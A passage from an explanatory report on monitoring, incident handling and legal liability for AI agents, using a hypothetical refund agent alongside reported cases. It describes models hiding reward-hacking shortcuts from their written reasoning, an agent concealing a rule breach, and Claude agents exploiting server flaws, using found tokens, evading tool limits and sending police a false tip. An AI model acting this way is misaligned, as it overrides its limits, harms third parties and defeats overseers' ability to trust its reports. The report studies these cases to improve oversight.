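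Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning too. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

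*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. If those signs are a fair count of shortcuts, by the end the model was taking about four times as many without mentioning them. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

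An investigator reading the reasoning would have learned of about 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. The reasoning was still useful, but finding no mention of a shortcut in it had become much weaker evidence that nothing was wrong.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training can favour convenient justifications even if nobody grades the reasoning, because a model that justifies breaking a rule may earn more reward for completing the task. The paper analyses incentives and does not measure how often this happens.

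Agents are also becoming harder to monitor. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Both abilities make the written reasoning less useful for monitoring, and the researchers expect this kind of monitoring to become harder as models grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

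An agent's reasoning is most convincing as evidence when it counts against the agent. The forum post *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the agent recognised a clear rule and a way to comply with it, then broke the rule and considered how to conceal this. Its answer to the user hid the breach. This is a single case, but the answer alone could not have shown that the agent had recognised the rule.

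A complete record of inputs and tool calls can establish that the agent received a notice marked "cancelled" and requested €180 anyway. The agent's reasoning can suggest why, and may give an investigator a hypothesis to test. The retailer should not clear an agent, a provider or an employee based on that reasoning alone. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues more broadly that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not make AI harder to scrutinize to improve its performance.

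### What it costs to keep good records

Storage is usually a small part of the cost. If each refund takes six model calls and the scaffolding saves 30 kilobytes of text per call, 4,000 refunds a day produce 720 megabytes of logs, or about 263 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Reading the logs costs much more. At the pace of the experts who labelled Who&When, reviewing all 312 faulty refunds would take about 143 hours. The retailer could instead compare ten of them in under five hours, and would probably see that they all relied on the same notice.

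Full records also put customers' privacy at risk. Someone asking for a refund on a recalled product might describe an injury to their child, and the full record would store this alongside their name and address. The retailer could keep the messages for three months and the rest of the record for several years, but it would need to suspend deletion if it discovered an incident. Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act require logs for high-risk systems. Many agents fall outside that category, so their deployers must choose a retention period themselves. Mavračić's validator offers little help with this choice because it accepts logs kept for a single day as long as someone reviews them daily.

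Deleting a message can also break the hash chain, since each hash depends on everything in the entry. The usual solution is to store the message separately and put only its hash in the log, calculated with a secret random value so that nobody can work out a short message by guessing. If the retailer later deletes the message and the random value, the chain can still be verified. An investigator can then confirm that a message existed but can't read it.

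Logs can also leak secrets. The tool call to the payment agent contains a token, and anyone who reads the log before the token expires might be able to use it. The scaffolding should replace the token with an identifier for it before adding the entry to the chain, because removing a secret afterwards looks the same as tampering. Customers also paste card numbers into complaints, and a filter that looks for 16 digits in a row may miss a number typed with spaces.

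The retailer's log ends when its request reaches the payment vendor, and the vendor's log begins there. To match the two logs, both companies need to save the same reference number for each refund. They also need accurate clocks, because if the vendor's clock were eight seconds slow, a payment could appear to come before its request. The retailer also needs a contractual right to the vendor's records, including the payment agent's inputs. Without that right, it may have only the less informative kind of log tested in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*.

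Even a complete log supports only an informed guess about the cause of a failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues in its title for running the agent again with a changed history. Some methods already run such tests, including REFLECT, which *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes as applying a fix for each suspected cause and replaying the run to see whether the failure disappears.

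The retailer would have to replay the refund with saved tool results and a dummy payment tool, since a live agent might send the customer another €180. One replay would prove little, because a model's output is usually partly random. If the agent paid in 95 of 100 replays with the original notice and in 3 of 100 with a clearly worded one, the retailer would have good evidence that the wording contributed to the mistake. It could run these replays only if the provider still offered the same version of the model, and providers regularly retire old versions.

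## Detecting, stopping and reporting incidents

Replaying a refund can explain the agent's mistake, but by then the money has gone. To lose less, the retailer has to notice the mistake while the agent is still paying out refunds, and be able to stop the agent.

### Signals, baselines and thresholds

Monitoring needs a signal to watch, a baseline for what is normal, and a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the retailer's software keeps a running count of refunds over the past ten minutes. The normal average is about 28, but the count varies by chance. If customers ask for refunds independently and at a steady rate, a standard approximation for random counts gives these results:

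| Alarm when the count reaches | False alarms | Wrong refunds before the alarm | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | About ten a day | 13 | €2,340 |
| 50 | About one a week | 23 | €4,140 |
| 60 | About one every 14 years | 33 | €5,940 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 40 saves €1,800 in a mistake like this one, but staff would soon ignore an alarm that goes off ten times a day. One false alarm a week seems tolerable.

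Real demand is less steady than this. If requests double on Monday evenings, the average rises to 56 and an alarm set at 50 goes off for most of the evening. The retailer therefore needs a separate baseline for each hour and weekday, and has to update them as its business grows. But if the agent misread slightly more notices each week, the updated baseline would rise along with the losses and the alarm might never sound.

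Choosing a better signal helps more than adjusting the threshold. The retailer could count recall refunds for products with no live recall, a number that should normally be zero. An alarm on the fifth such refund would come within 40 seconds. But this signal has the same weakness as a written rule, since the retailer would choose it only after thinking of cancelled recalls.

### What NIST found unsolved

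*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems that people run into when they monitor AI in use. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance, and large-scale effects on people.

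The retailer's main problem would fall under the first category. Monitoring software often can't compare an AI system's output with correct answers, because those answers arrive late, cost too much or don't exist. The retailer could count refunds immediately, but it learned only the next day that they were wrong. Workshop participants also asked how to set baselines, how far a system may depart from them before someone reviews it, and how to detect drift, a gradual change in its data or performance.

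Some other problems are worse for agents. Logs are scattered across machines and companies, and communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same moment. A model may also behave better when it detects monitoring, in which case a lack of alerts is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Such a plan is a surprisingly basic thing to lack, and the gap is more a management problem than a technical one. Others blamed the cost of monitoring, which they said customers had to be willing to pay for. Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, in which people look where data is easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be. The retailer would make this mistake if it monitored the share of complaints resolved.

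Rao and colleagues report what people said and wrote but do not test any monitoring method. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, so some complaints about missing tools may be out of date. The lack of correct answers is less likely to go away, because better software cannot determine whether a refund was due if the retailer's own records are ambiguous.

### Stopping the agent

An alarm saves nothing until the agent stops. Suppose the alarm sounds after three minutes, the manager on duty takes five minutes to read it and make a decision, and switching the agent off takes another two:

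| Minutes since the mistake began | Event | Wrong refunds so far | Loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The alarm sounds | 23 | €4,140 |
| 8 | The manager decides to stop the agent | 62 | €11,160 |
| 10 | The agent stops | 78 | €14,040 |
| 40 | The mistake ends if nobody intervenes | 312 | €56,160 |

Stopping the agent after ten minutes saves €42,120. But 55 of the 78 wrong refunds, worth €9,900, go out after the alarm, so the retailer would gain more from a faster response than from a more sensitive alarm. It could pause the agent automatically and consult the manager afterwards. A false alarm would then delay some refunds for a few minutes.

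Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop of this kind that the company built for its own tests. A classifier, a program that sorts events into categories, looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly reach the internet. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

The least disruptive way to stop an agent is to pause it, so that the scaffolding carries out no more tool calls. Pausing preserves the agent's memory and unfinished work, which investigators may need. But pausing depends on the scaffolding working properly, and an agent that runs on several machines may continue on one that did not receive the command.

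Revoking the agent's credentials is more robust, provided the payment service checks with the retailer before each payment. The service then refuses the agent's requests, whatever the agent's own software does. But revocation may leave work half done. For example, the agent might have promised a customer a refund that it can no longer request. The retailer should probably pause the agent, then revoke its credentials, then ask the vendor to hold any payments already queued.

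### Undoing the damage

Suppose 30 of the 78 payments are still waiting in the vendor's system. The vendor can cancel them, which saves €5,400. For the other 48, worth €8,640, the retailer has to ask customers to return the money. Some will have spent it, and some will reasonably object that the retailer told them it was due. The retailer may decide that a dispute over €180 is not worth pursuing.

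The agent also wrote to these customers about a recall that no longer existed. Some may have thrown the product away or worried that it had hurt their children. A second message can correct the facts, but it cannot restore a discarded product or undo the worry. One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues, "If harm arises, is there some way to backtrack?" Many actions cannot be undone, such as disclosing a customer's address or deleting a file with no backup.

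Before restarting the agent, the retailer should correct the notice, add a check on the recall's status and confirm that the check blocks the original mistake. It could then let the agent handle a small share of refunds for a day or two. Restarting it as soon as the count returns to normal would be unwise, since the count may have fallen only because customers stopped asking.

### The federal key practices

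On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published a more organised procedure, with ten practices in five stages. The last column of the table applies the practices to the retailer, an example that does not come from the document.

| Stage | Key practices | What the retailer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond | Cap refunds, build an off switch and rehearse using it |
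| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Count recall refunds, and plant a false one to test the alarm |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Save the recall notice and pause the agent |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Test the new check before restarting |
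| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly | Write to the customers and both vendors, and find out whether any authority needs to know |

NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to prepare for incidents by giving an agent only the access its task requires, routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and telling it clearly what its task and limits are. Organisations should also expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Most business software is designed on the assumption that authorised users will not search for such weaknesses, and the agencies advise against assuming this of an agent.

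They also recommend drills, a channel for outsiders to report incidents, and criteria for scoring the severity of incidents. But they list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each organisation has to create its own.

The agencies wrote these voluntary practices mainly for training and evaluation, though some may also apply to deployers. The practices are meant for highly capable agents that work on long tasks with little supervision, so a support agent that looks up orders and pays refunds is at the edge of their scope. The retailer could still use the five stages as a plan, but it does not need to worry about an agent copying its own model weights, one of the dangers the agencies highlight.

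#### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight set by their operator. The limits may be explicit or implicit. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

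If an agent obeys a prompt injection, NIST, NSA and CISA count its actions as instructed, so they do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. The same 312 refunds could therefore fall into different categories:

| What happened | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the notice, and the retailer had authorised only refunds it owed | Control incident | Nobody directed the agent to pay these refunds, and they broke a limit on its task |
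| The agent misread the notice, and the retailer had authorised any refund up to €200 | Unclear | The agent kept to the written limit but arguably broke an implicit one |
| A fraudster hid an instruction to pay in the notice | Cybersecurity incident | The attacker instructed the agent |
| The agent misread the notice, but the policy engine held the first refund | Near-miss | No money moved, but a mistake was imminent |

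The first classification is open to challenge, because the agent did not evade any control and the case could be called an ordinary error. But the agencies give unauthorised financial transactions as an example of a control incident, and €56,160 is a significant sum for most retailers. The second row shows a weakness in the definition, because an operator with vague rules can more easily argue that its agent broke none of them. Including implicit limits reduces this problem but does not remove it.

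Knowing whether an attacker planted text or the agent misread a notice helps the retailer fix the cause. After an attack, the retailer needs to find out who planted the text and whether other pages contain it, and decide whether to call the police. After a misreading, it needs a clearer notice and a better check. But the retailer will not know at first which of these happened, so it should stop the agent and save the evidence in the same way for both, and classify the incident later.

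### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic published the most detailed recent account of such incidents on 9 October 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Park (2026) gives examples in a Korean-language summary for the developers' forum PyTorchKR:

| What Claude did | Example |
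|---|---|
| Used a software flaw to run commands on a server | A university's analysis tool returned errors, so Claude obtained its code and ran the calculation through a flaw that let outsiders submit commands |
| Submitted a sensitive form | Claude sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to the police |
| Reached data behind a token or a fee | Claude found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map website and queried the server directly |
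| Got around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages | Claude used a free link-shortening service when an address was too long for the tool |

In these cases, Claude was doing ordinary tasks such as searching the web, analysing scientific data and filling in forms, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. Deployers should recognise the problem, since persistence is part of the reason people buy agents.

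#### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The police case began on 18 July 2026. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips from the public. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there, and submitted it.

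Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the company said then that it would publish an account on 9 October. The police did not know about the submission until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator.

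The police were still angry. In a statement quoted by Fortune, they reminded companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and called on them to take all necessary steps to keep their systems from giving false information to law enforcement. Authorities also called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that police officials later met Anthropic's representatives.

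Anthropic judged that all the cases it had found in these four categories had minimal real-world impact. This seems right for the tip, but largely by luck, because a spam filter that Anthropic did not control stopped it from reaching detectives who might have spent days on it.

The task was also badly designed, since a model asked to invent and perform tasks on random web pages should be expected to submit some forms. A narrower instruction, such as "fill in the form but do not send it", might have prevented this case, though it would not be a reliable control. Fortune reports another case in which a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

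Anthropic is clearly accountable for the tip, because it developed the model, ran it and set the task, whereas the retailer's mistake involves at least three companies. Even with only one company responsible for the tip, the people affected waited nearly 12 weeks to hear about it.

#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Park, access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It thinks that stating the target, the permitted actions and the network boundary more clearly might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

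Cutting off internet access will work well for tests that don't need it. Because customers' agents need access, their deployers will have to rely on the training and on controls such as allowlists and requiring approval before an agent submits a form.

#### How Anthropic searched its records

Anthropic found most of these cases by searching transcripts, the saved records of what its models did. The search began in July, and an earlier part of it shows how easily an incident can stay hidden. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet.

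The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and noticed them only in August, while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluation group. These transcripts contained the fourth incident, which had happened in January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Some automation was unavoidable, because a person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 years of full-time work. However, one Claude model was checking the work of others, and they may share blind spots.

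The logs existed all along, since the searches could not have worked without them. Nobody had looked at the right ones in time.

### Telling affected parties, governments and the public

The retailer's first duty after stopping the agent is to tell the people who can still limit the harm. Customers need to know that their product is safe and whether they must return the money. The payment vendor may still be able to cancel payments. The retailer should also tell the support agent's provider, because other retailers may use the same agent and the provider may not know how it behaves there. According to research that Rao and colleagues cite, developers often know little about how customers use their models unless a deployer tells them.

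Companies that run agents also need to hear from outsiders, who will sometimes notice strange behaviour first. Park reports that the operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service, contacted Anthropic about Claude's use of it. The reporting channel that the agencies recommend is meant for this sort of warning and costs very little to set up.

Governments can warn other organisations and see patterns that a single company cannot. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved in its cases. Such reporting is voluntary for most organisations, apart from legal duties such as those in Article 73 of the EU AI Act. One participant quoted by Rao and colleagues did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

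Public reports let other deployers learn from a mistake but can also help attackers. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. These are good reasons, but the missing information makes it hard for outsiders to check the claim that the impact was minimal. The Philadelphia case is better documented, largely because the police spoke about it themselves.

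Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. One of its practices is to coordinate with affected parties, and another includes a channel for their reports. But the practices are voluntary and depend on the operator to notice the incident and disclose it. The police had the false tip in their records for 81 days and could not have known that an AI model had written it. Victims would be better protected if agents had to identify themselves when they submitted a form, because the recipient could then complain without waiting for the operator.

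### What incident databases can show

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents in databases such as the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI Incident Tracker. Each database uses its own criteria, according to work cited by Rao and colleagues. Experts do not agree on what counts as an AI incident, so the same event might appear in one database and not in another.

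These collections cannot show how often agents fail. Much of what people record depends on news coverage, and companies have little incentive to report their own mistakes. A murder tip written by an AI makes headlines, while a retailer that loses €56,160 may write off the loss without reporting it. The collections also leave out the number of times agents did the same task correctly. Fifty wrong refunds would be 1% of 5,000 refunds but 0.0001% of 50 million.

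Harm spread thinly over many people is especially hard to record. If an agent underpaid 100,000 customers by 20 cents each, they would lose €20,000 in total, and perhaps nobody would complain.

The number of recorded incidents is also a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic has several entries partly because it searched 481 million transcripts and published what it found. Fortune notes that OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September. A company that never searches its logs could have a much worse record but no entries, and ranking providers by entries would reward it for not searching.

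Databases are more useful for finding out how agents fail. One well-described case is enough to show that a failure is possible, and a deployer can turn the case into a test. After reading about Philadelphia, for example, the retailer could give its agent a dummy complaint form on another company's website and see whether the agent submits it.

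## Legal duties and liability for what agents do

After the retailer has stopped its agent and written to its customers, somebody still has to bear the loss of any of the €56,160 it cannot recover, and voluntary frameworks cannot determine who. A law can require companies to keep logs and monitor their systems before anything goes wrong, as the European Union's AI Act does for some uses of AI. Who pays afterwards depends mostly on contract law, negligence and product liability.

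### The AI Act's duties for systems in use

The AI Act applies to providers that supply AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Its main duties for running systems apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
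| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it safely |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
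| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, following a written plan (post-market monitoring) |
| 73 | Mainly the provider | Report serious incidents to a national authority |

Article 26 also requires a deployer to tell the provider and the authority, and to suspend use, if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. After a serious incident, the deployer must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

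These are much firmer answers to "who could stop it?" and "what record shows what happened?" than anything in the AI RMF, but they leave a lot open. Article 12 gives the purposes of a log, such as identifying risks and supporting monitoring, but it lists specific entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. A log could probably comply without recording which authority an agent relied on for each tool call. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If a rejected job applicant sues after eight months, the company may have already lawfully deleted the logs, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

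A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Paying €56,160 to the wrong customers fits none of these well, so the retailer's mistake would probably not be reportable even if its agent were high-risk.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

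Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect six days earlier, postponed them. Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. They published the first standard, on quality management, that same month.

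The postponement does not mention Article 72, on post-market monitoring, or Article 73, on incident reporting, which are in a different chapter. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only Chapter III, so on paper both articles have applied since August 2026. But Article 6, which defines high-risk systems, is in the postponed part, so a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor yet. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until September 2027, which suggests that little is expected before then.

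Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider sells the first unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) A vendor could therefore release a hiring agent in November 2027 and stay outside those rules for years. Vendors often replace an agent's underlying model, which might count as a significant change, but the Act has no specific rule on this.

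### Why the refund agent falls outside

The retailer's support agent can pay out up to €800,000 a day. This limit does not affect its legal class, because Annex III lists uses of AI, and customer refunds are not among them. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and essential services, and companies and courts cannot add to it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explain that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act, because it does not change what the system is for. A program that sorts CVs for a human recruiter is therefore high-risk, while an agent that spends money unsupervised may not be.

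A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents before sale. This works for a credit-scoring program, but a general agent gets its purpose from whoever instructs it after the provider has written those documents.

Under the draft guidelines, a system's intended uses depend on how the provider presents it. If the provider markets a system for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising contradicts it. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that it may set a demanding standard.

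The presumption would stop a vendor from selling an agent for "any office task" and then disclaiming responsibility when a customer uses it for hiring. But if the vendor's marketing were too broad, the retailer's agent could count as high-risk even if it only handled refunds, and the retailer would then have to assign trained overseers and keep logs. Vendors can avoid this by describing their agents more narrowly, which would leave more agents outside the rules.

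The guidelines mention agents directly in one place. When several AI systems, including "agentic AI systems that coordinate and interact through linked actions", work together towards a high-risk purpose, the European Commission would assess them as a single system. A company could not avoid the high-risk rules by having one agent read CVs, another score them and a third write the shortlist. The retailer's two agents are unaffected, since their combined purpose is still to pay refunds.

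All of this is provisional because the guidelines are still a draft. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes between companies.

The refund agent's provider does have one relevant duty under the Act. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are using AI, unless this is obvious.

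### The same agent screening job applicants

Suppose in January 2028 a manager at the retailer connects the support agent to a mailbox with 200 applications for a warehouse job and asks it to pick the best 20. The model and scaffolding have not changed, but Annex III covers systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates.

| | Handling refunds | Screening applicants |
|---|---|---|
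| On the high-risk list | No | Yes |
| Logs kept for six months | Not required by the Act | Required |
| A competent person able to override and stop the agent | Not required by the Act | Required |
| What the people affected must learn | That they are dealing with AI | That the retailer is using a high-risk system to help decide on their application |
| Reports of serious incidents | Not required by the Act | Required, for example after unlawful discrimination |
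| Who has the provider's duties | The agent's vendor | Possibly the retailer |

The last row could surprise the retailer most. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The manager's one-sentence instruction in a chat window would have been enough to do this. The obligations include technical documentation, risk management and a formal assessment of whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

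The vendor must then give the retailer the information and technical help it needs, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one. The European Union added breaches of this duty to the offences that can lead to a fine.

The Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but probably not the retailer's agent, even if it only prepares a list and a person decides whom to interview. The exemption doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do the job probably counts as profiling. Angene (2026) advises employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, even when a human makes the final choice.

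The rules also depend on somebody noticing the new use. The vendor may not see the manager's instruction, and the national authority won't. A policy engine that blocks the agent from the recruitment mailbox would work better than a warning in the manual, and it would keep the agent in the legal class its provider chose.

Job applicants have some protection before December 2027. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person generally has a right to human intervention and to contest the decision. In the United States, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday after more than 100 employers that used its screening tools had rejected him. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers'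 legal agent, and in May 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age-discrimination claim. The rulings show that a provider can face claims directly from people its customers turned down, but they did not decide whether Workday's software discriminated.

### The EU's powers over model developers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these rules apply regardless of what a customer does with the model. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these developers.

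The AI Office has already used its powers in connection with agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The requests concerned security, external evaluation and monitoring.

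Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, both report that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test that reaches real companies because of a faulty set-up does not fit clearly into either category.

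The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office more power over agents whose developer also made the underlying model. The Office can order that developer to explain the system and preserve data, and can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the developer complies. The retailer, as an ordinary deployer, would still answer to its national authority.

### Who is bound by what an agent does

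In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of US law, excludes computer programs from this role. Courts generally treat software as a tool and attribute its actions to whoever uses it.

Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two companies' software can form a contract even if no person at either company knew about it. The United Nations' *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a text that countries can adopt, attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under the Model Law, however, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

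Under rules like these, the retailer could not disown the 312 requests by telling its payment vendor that the agent made them. Its best argument would be that the vendor should have recognised them as a mistake. That argument would be weak for any single €180 refund but somewhat stronger by the 200th request.

A Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), shows how courts may handle mistakes made by automated systems. A fault on a trading platform led programs to exchange cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the platform reversed the trades. The Court of Appeal held that the platform had no right to reverse them. To decide whether one side had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. This test suits software with fixed steps but would be difficult to apply to an agent, since nobody programs its response to a particular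 input.

Companies are also responsible for what their software tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to pay. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

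This small-claims ruling binds no other court, and the chatbot only gave information, but the ruling's reasoning still fits the retailer's case. The customers closest to Moffatt's position are those who threw away a safe product because the agent told them it was under recall. They lost something by relying on wrong information, so they would have a reasonable case for keeping the money. Customers who still have the product have a weaker case, because most legal systems let a payer reclaim money paid by mistake, though some protect a recipient who has already spent it in good faith.

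### Negligence and the autonomy defence

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. If the support agent sent one customer's medical complaint to another, the first customer could argue that the retailer should have checked outgoing messages. Voluntary frameworks may matter because a court can look at published guidance when deciding what a careful deployer would have done. A retailer with no cap, alarm or off switch would struggle to defend itself when several governments had recommended them.

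A negligence claim is less useful to the retailer, which lost only money. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, particularly between companies that could have dealt with the risk in a contract.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that someone else was partly at fault. The retailer and its vendors can therefore still blame one another, but they cannot use the agent's autonomy as a defence.

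There is still little case law on autonomous agents. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop through a customer's Amazon account. The central question is whether the customer's permission is enough when the website's owner has refused. A federal judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and Perplexity appealed. Bot Mutiny also lists a lawsuit over the OpenAI agent that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Several US senators from both parties want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

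### The new Product Liability Directive

Since the 1980s, European consumers have been able to claim compensation for defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A new Product Liability Directive extends this right to software, including AI that a company supplies as an online service. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive has several features that matter for agents:

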